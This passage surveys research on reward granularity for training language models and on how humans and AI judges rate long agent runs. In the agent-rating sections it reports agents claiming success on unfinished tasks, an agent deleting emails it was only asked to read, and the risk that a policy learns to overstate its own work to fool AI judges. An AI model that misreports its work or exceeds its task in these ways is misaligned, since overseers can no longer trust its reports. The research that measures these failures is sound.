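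The reward model scores each segment, and the average score goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the reward model can be trained on whole-response comparisons alone. During PPO, every token in a segment gets an equal share of its reward. Yin and colleagues trained the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini with rewards for units of different sizes. Models from the GPT-4 family judged the results. Results on the first two benchmarks are wins against a fixed model, and results on the third are scores out of 10.

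| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9% | 25.1% | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 |
| Short segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 |

Rewards for short segments worked best on all three benchmarks, but finer rewards weren't always better. Sentence rewards did worse than whole-response rewards on the first benchmark, and token rewards did worse than whole-response rewards on the second. With two other starting models, segment rewards again worked best, and token rewards mostly did better than whole-response rewards.

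The advantage of segments depended on how their rewards were rescaled. PPO works best if developers rescale rewards to a standard range, and Yin and colleagues did this separately for different positions in the response. With three simpler ways of handling the rewards, the AlpacaEval result fell to between 17% and 20%, below the 27% for a whole-response reward. One possible reason is that the reward model learns from the average of the segment rewards, but PPO maximises their sum. If typical segments have rewards above zero, the policy can increase the sum by adding more segments, and the simpler methods did produce longer responses.

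Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) had more success with sentences in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. As in redistribution, they define a sentence's reward as the change in score from its beginning to its end, but they build this definition into the model's training. If every sentence had equal weight, the changes would add up to the final score, and the result would be an ordinary whole-response model. The model therefore also learns how much weight to give each sentence.

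The sentence-level reward model chose the better response on 80.7% of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 78.0% for a whole-response model and 76.4% for a token-level one. Most of the gain came from reasoning tasks. In policy training, the model trained with sentence rewards won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with whole-response rewards, with the AI model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Adjusting for response length reduced this to 51.4%. With 805 prompts, a result that close to 50% could be due to chance, so much of the apparent improvement may come from longer answers.

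Token rewards should work best when a program can check every token. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) covers such a case, in which a model finds a document by writing out its identifier and the correct identifier is known. Even with this exact feedback, token rewards only slightly raised the share of searches that put the right document first when the training algorithm was kept the same, from 39.1% to 39.6% on one dataset and from 48.8% to 50.0% on another.

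### Process and outcome rewards in mathematics

Mathematics allows a stricter test than chat because a program can check the final answer, so nobody has to judge which policy is better. On math problems, researchers compare outcome rewards, which depend only on the answer, with process rewards, which score each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes hybrids that add the two.

Early results favoured step labels for the quality of reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) summarises a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, in which training on outcomes needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, and step labels greatly reduced the reasoning errors. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used its human step labels to choose among finished solutions, so its results don't show that step labels would train a better policy.

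Palandye and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. The model solved 63.7% of the test problems with this reward and 53.8% with an outcome reward. An equal mixture of the two gave 57.4%. A mixture with only 10% process reward gave 49.3%, less than the outcome reward alone. The researchers attribute this lower score to conflicting signals.

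The process reward helped by giving partial marks. If all five attempts at a problem are wrong, an outcome reward scores them all 0 and the model learns nothing, but scoring each attempt by its share of correct steps can still rank them. Better credit assignment can't explain the ten-point gain, because the training algorithm, GRPO, still gave every token in a solution the same credit. Reasoning quality probably didn't improve. According to the abstract, process rewards made the reasoning more valid, but in the detailed results 22% of solutions were logically well formed under process rewards, compared with 40% under outcome rewards. That check covered only 45 problems. The process-trained model also wrote far too many steps and sometimes repeated them. Under this reward, repeating a correct step could raise the score of a solution with two correct steps out of four from 0.5 to 0.6.

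The most thorough recent comparison, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), accounts for the compute that process rewards use. It covers 1,668 training runs on six models with up to 4 billion parameters. The main process reward needed no human labels. The researchers cut each solution at five points, estimated the chance of success at each cut from four sampled endings, and rewarded each segment with the change in that chance. If two of the four endings sampled before a segment were correct and none of the four sampled after it were, the segment's reward was −0.5.

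This provides finer credit but requires generating many more tokens. If the cuts are evenly spaced, the twenty endings contain about ten times as much text as the solution. That fits the reported figure that 91% of all generated tokens were in endings that training then discarded. For the same number of tokens, training made 584 updates to the model with outcome rewards and 50 with process rewards. The table shows the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

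| What the two methods had in equal amounts | Accuracy with process rewards, compared with outcome rewards |
|---|---|
| Updates to the model | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

With one ending per cut instead of four, process rewards still trailed outcome rewards by 6.8 points for equal tokens and 2.2 points for equal time. In a separate experiment with equal updates, adding a small amount of process reward made no meaningful difference, and adding a large amount lowered performance by 12.4 points. None of the four kinds of finer reward that Singh and colleagues tested beat outcome rewards for equal training time.

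Singh and colleagues got better results with a change that required fewer resources. They kept the outcome reward but chose problems that the model had about an even chance of solving, so that its attempts would include both successes and failures. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, though doubling the initial learning rate raised it nearly as much.

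These results count strongly against estimating step values by repeated sampling, at least for small models and short solutions. They are less relevant to human step labels, which a developer can collect once and reuse through a reward model. Outcome rewards can also teach a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trains models to judge whether a whole solution is correct. One model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 also became better at finding faulty steps. Another, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly improved at judging whole solutions but later got worse at judging steps, perhaps because it had found a shortcut to the overall verdict.

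Process rewards may be most useful when outcome rewards stop improving the model. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes such a case with AI agents that analyse data. Under outcome rewards alone, the agent's choices became steadily less varied, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. With process rewards, its choices stayed more varied, its reward kept rising, and it ended up more accurate on two benchmarks.

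## Rating long runs by AI agents

An AI agent that books a trip or repairs software may click, type, run commands and edit files hundreds of times before anyone judges its work. Later actions build on the results of earlier ones. The rater sees only a record of the work and has to infer what happened to the website or the codebase, whereas someone rating a chatbot can see everything the user receives.

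### Reconstructing a run

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies how to judge agents that operate browsers, phones and desktop computers. Each record interleaves screenshots with the agent's reasoning and actions, and the longest have 100 steps. The agent's closing message can mislead a rater. Many of the hardest failures were *false successes*, in which the agent said it had finished a task when it hadn't. In other runs, something went wrong midway and left no trace on the last screens.

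An agent can also complete its task and still do damage. The rater guidelines give the example of an agent that deletes emails when the user only asked it to read them. Raters also had to fail any agent that guessed the answer instead of finding or checking it in the environment, even if the answer was correct.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps that fail because of one early decision. The later steps may all be sensible given that decision, so a rater who looks only at where the run visibly failed may blame the wrong step.

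### Human verdicts on complete runs

For OSReward, six computer science graduate students labelled 1,128 runs as successes or failures. Three of them independently judged each run after viewing every screenshot, and wrote down their reasons. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 1,019. Reviewers also re-examined 373 difficult runs and corrected 18 wrong labels. The work took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 minutes per run.

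In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked a narrower question about customer-service agents in a simulation. Six software engineers and researchers compared pairs of runs on a single criterion: friendliness, clarity or whether the agent had settled the customer's problem. They worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged 75 pairs.

Wang and colleagues relied mainly on AI judges to label the 1,171 pairs of runs in their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench. To audit the labels, they had two people independently judge 291 of the pairs.

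| Project | Question for the raters | Items | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Did the agent complete the task? | 1,128 runs | 83.3% between two raters; 75% unanimous |
| Chang and colleagues | Which run is better on this criterion? | 150 pairs | 67.6% between two raters; 51% unanimous |
| Wang and colleagues | Which run is better under the rubric for this situation? | 291 pairs | Kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 |

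The 83.3% agreement rate is higher than the usual 60% to 75% for comparisons of chatbot responses, probably because whether an agent completed a task is a more factual question than which response is better. If raters err independently, each is right about 91% of the time. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797. If the raters called 43% of runs successes, as in the finished dataset, an ordinary correction for chance would give about 0.66. The re-examination concentrated on runs the raters had disagreed on, so it could have missed errors that all three shared.

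Asking about a single criterion did not produce high agreement in PADMÉ, where alpha was only 0.35. This may be partly because the researchers made the pairs by instructing the agent to do badly, acceptably or well on the criterion, and the instruction didn't always work. Most raters preferred the run instructed to do better in 45 of 50 pairs on friendliness, 34 of 50 on solving the problem and 31 of 50 on clarity. An automatic check of the outcome gave both runs the same score in 82% of the problem-solving pairs in the full dataset, so the runs that raters compared may have differed little.

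The high kappas for Plan-RewardBench were measured on easier material. Wang and colleagues had dropped pairs that remained ambiguous after review before the audit began, and about 30% of the runs contained deliberate edits or planted errors. The kappas also measure the two people's agreement with each other, not with the AI judges' labels.

### Where AI judges go wrong

Sun and colleagues compared the verdicts of 27 AI models with the human verdicts. The best model matched the human verdict on 89.7% of all runs, but on only 69.7% of the 284 hardest. Calling every one of those 284 runs a failure would have scored the same on them. Two thirds of the models' errors were incomplete tasks accepted as complete.

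The models relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the models saw changed it by less than half a point. A policy in training could exploit this by learning to describe its work more favourably. Adding more models helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. A vote among the top three gained only about one point over the best single model.

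Finer ratings were even harder. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest judges, used a two-level scale to rate how well the agent had kept to the user's request. Its accuracy averaged 59% across the two levels, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark can't show whether judges notice lasting damage in a successful run, because the researchers removed the only such run as a safety concern.

On Plan-RewardBench, the best judge chose the right run about 70% of the time, and several judges did worse than chance when the material exceeded 32,000 tokens. Some judges rewarded needless tool calls or pointless repeats of a failed call. In long conversations, judges often overlooked a final safety violation that followed helpful turns. People tend to make the opposite error and give endings too much weight. Newer models may do better on both benchmarks.

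### Outcomes from real software work

Outside benchmarks, people rarely rate their sessions with a coding agent. A common substitute is whether developers *merge* the resulting change, meaning they accept it into the project's code. But a merge comes late and covers a lot of work at once, and developers may first revert some of the agent's code or add their own fixes.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tried to trace these outcomes back to parts of a session. They split about 38,000 conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares that it has finished. A code change consists of *commits*, or saved batches of edits, and the team matched commits to the segments that had produced them. They could then calculate how much of each segment's code survived:

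survival = the segment's lines that remain in the merged change / all lines that the segment added or modified

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, the user asks for a different approach, and the agent replaces 80 of those lines in the next segment. If developers merge the result without further edits, the first segment has a survival of 0.2 and the second a survival of 1. With a label based only on the merge, both segments would count as equally successful.

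Only 4% of the segments had a survival label, and 6% had a merge label. A segment in which the agent just answers a question produces no commit, so it gets no survival label. Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a harmful line of code survives if nobody notices it.

To learn from the unlabelled segments, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model check every segment for 24 features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request or skipped tests. They gave o3 the record and the user's next message, but not the outcome. They then trained a *critic*, a small model that predicts these features together with the outcome.

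The table shows the results of two tests of the critics. One measures AUC, the chance that a critic scores a random successful segment above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the other, the critic picked one of eight attempts at each of 148 software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks code with automatic tests.

| What the critic learned to predict | AUC on real sessions | Picked a correct attempt |
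|---|---|---|
| Test results on benchmark tasks only | 0.45–0.48 | 45.6% |
| Merge | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge and the 24 features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Full survival (yes or no) and the features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Survival of at least half (yes or no) and the features | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Exact survival and the features | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Critics trained only on benchmark tasks could not predict what happened to code in real projects. Wang and colleagues also conclude that whether code survives is a better training signal than whether it is merged, because the best survival critic reached an AUC of 0.69 and the comparable merge critic 0.58. But they tested each critic on the outcome it had learned to predict, and without the 24 features the two kinds of critic scored almost the same. Adding the features raised AUC in only one of four cases,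 though it helped critics pick between attempts in three of the four.

The researchers also used the best critic to choose training examples for a coding model. This raised the model's SWE-bench score from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six problems out of 500. Choosing segments whose code had fully survived raised it to 50.4%, so the real outcomes were more useful than the critic's predictions of them. But the average segment is 38,000 tokens long, and neither kind of label shows which step in it mattered.

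### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers call the search for that step *failure attribution*. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts label 184 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. The experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They sometimes had to visit a website an agent had used and check whether it lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it.

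It isn't always clear which step to blame for a failure. Zhang and colleagues blamed the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, assuming that the agents acted correctly from then on. Taken literally, this rule selects the first mistake of any kind, even one that the agents later repaired. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that seriousness can be subjective.

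*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for the step at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 5 and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 7. Under the 2025 definition the cause is step 5, but under the 2026 definition it is step 7, because the run could still have recovered until then. Training would therefore penalise a different agent for the same failure depending on which definition was used to label it.

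Experts labelled 220 failed runs for the 2026 dataset, including 44 by a coding agent. In the first round, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on which part of the system was responsible for the failure and 0.64 on the exact step. They agreed on the faulty step about as well as the students in OSReward agreed on whether a run had succeeded (an estimated 0.66). But the experts had an easier starting point because they already knew that every run had failed.

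AI models found the exact step much less often than they found the responsible agent or component, even when they knew the correct answer to the task.

| Test | Responsible agent or component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results of Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, reading the full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with the option to rerun parts | 66.7% | 33.3% |

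*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains one reason for the gap. An agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs each component had received and background information about the system, accuracy on the exact step fell from 30% to 17%. The two projects used different runs and definitions, so the table doesn't measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

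Newer models have taken over much of this labelling. *ReCast* (2026) used three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to look for the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 51% of the runs, and two of the three agreed on another 23%. People reviewed the remaining 26%. The models agreed far more often than chance would explain.

### Labelling every step

Naming one faulty step gives no credit for the useful work in a failed run. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model label each step by its effect on the conditions for success. For example, a shopping agent might need to find a product of the right type, size and scent within a price limit. The labelling model marks the steps that meet, break or repair each condition, and a formula turns these marks into rewards.

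The formula accounts for which conditions depend on others. If the agent switches to the wrong type of product, its choices of size and scent keep only about 37% of their credit at the standard setting, because they depend on the type, but its price check keeps full credit. When the researchers instead let a mistake reduce the credit for every later condition, whether or not it depended on the mistake, success on the shopping task fell from 63.2% to 49.0%.

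To test whether the step labels were repeatable, Chen and colleagues had the same model label 1,000 failed runs from a simulated household twice. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.84 for conditions met, 0.68 for conditions broken and 0.59 for repairs. The model was less consistent about mistakes and recoveries than about conditions met. Mistakes and recoveries are the events that matter most for identifying what caused a failure.

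Repeatable labels can still be wrong. An earlier version of the labelling prompt didn't attach the environment's response to the action that caused it, and 39.6% of the credit was assigned one turn too late. Attaching the response cut this to 0.7%. If the runs had been labelled twice with the old prompt, much of the credit would probably have gone to the same wrong turn both times.

In a separate audit of correctness, six reviewers examined the labels for 54 runs and judged 63% of them fully correct, 22% slightly wrong and 15% seriously wrong. The researchers had chosen mostly difficult runs, so the error rate on ordinary runs may be lower.

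The labels still improved training in some cases. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 96.9% of the household tasks when trained with the labels, compared with 86.9% when trained with a similar method that didn't use them. With 7 billion parameters, the gap was only half a percentage point, because both methods were close to 100%. Each figure comes from a single training run. On a question-answering task, rewarding progress alone eventually taught the policy to keep searching without answering, and the method beat its baseline only after the researchers added a reward for committing to an answer.

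It is thus easier to label an agent's steps than to be sure the labels are right. The environment's responses provide evidence about many steps, such as whether the agent picked up the right object. But to decide which mistake caused the failure, someone still has to imagine how the run would have gone without that mistake.

### Who judges what

Automatic tests, AI models and people now judge different parts of agents' work.

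| Judge | Main use | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Checking code, or the final records in a simulated shop or bank | Somebody has to write them for each task, and they miss qualities such as tone |
| AI models | Judging open-ended tasks and labelling runs or steps for training | They often accept incomplete work |
| People | Labelling reference datasets, settling disputed cases and deciding which code to merge | They are slow, and their everyday decisions cover many steps at once |

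In a pilot study by Sun and colleagues, even the best AI judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' automatic checks on about a quarter of desktop runs. Either the judge or the check could be wrong, since some checks and task descriptions are faulty.

Because human labels are expensive, Sun and colleagues had people label only their reference runs. They built a training set of about 100,000 examples from more than 300,000 verdicts by AI judges, keeping only the runs on which almost all the judges agreed. This removes many doubtful labels but also many of the hard cases. The larger of the two reward models trained on this data was right on 62.7% of the hardest runs. The best judge they had tested was right on 69.7%, but it cost far more to use.
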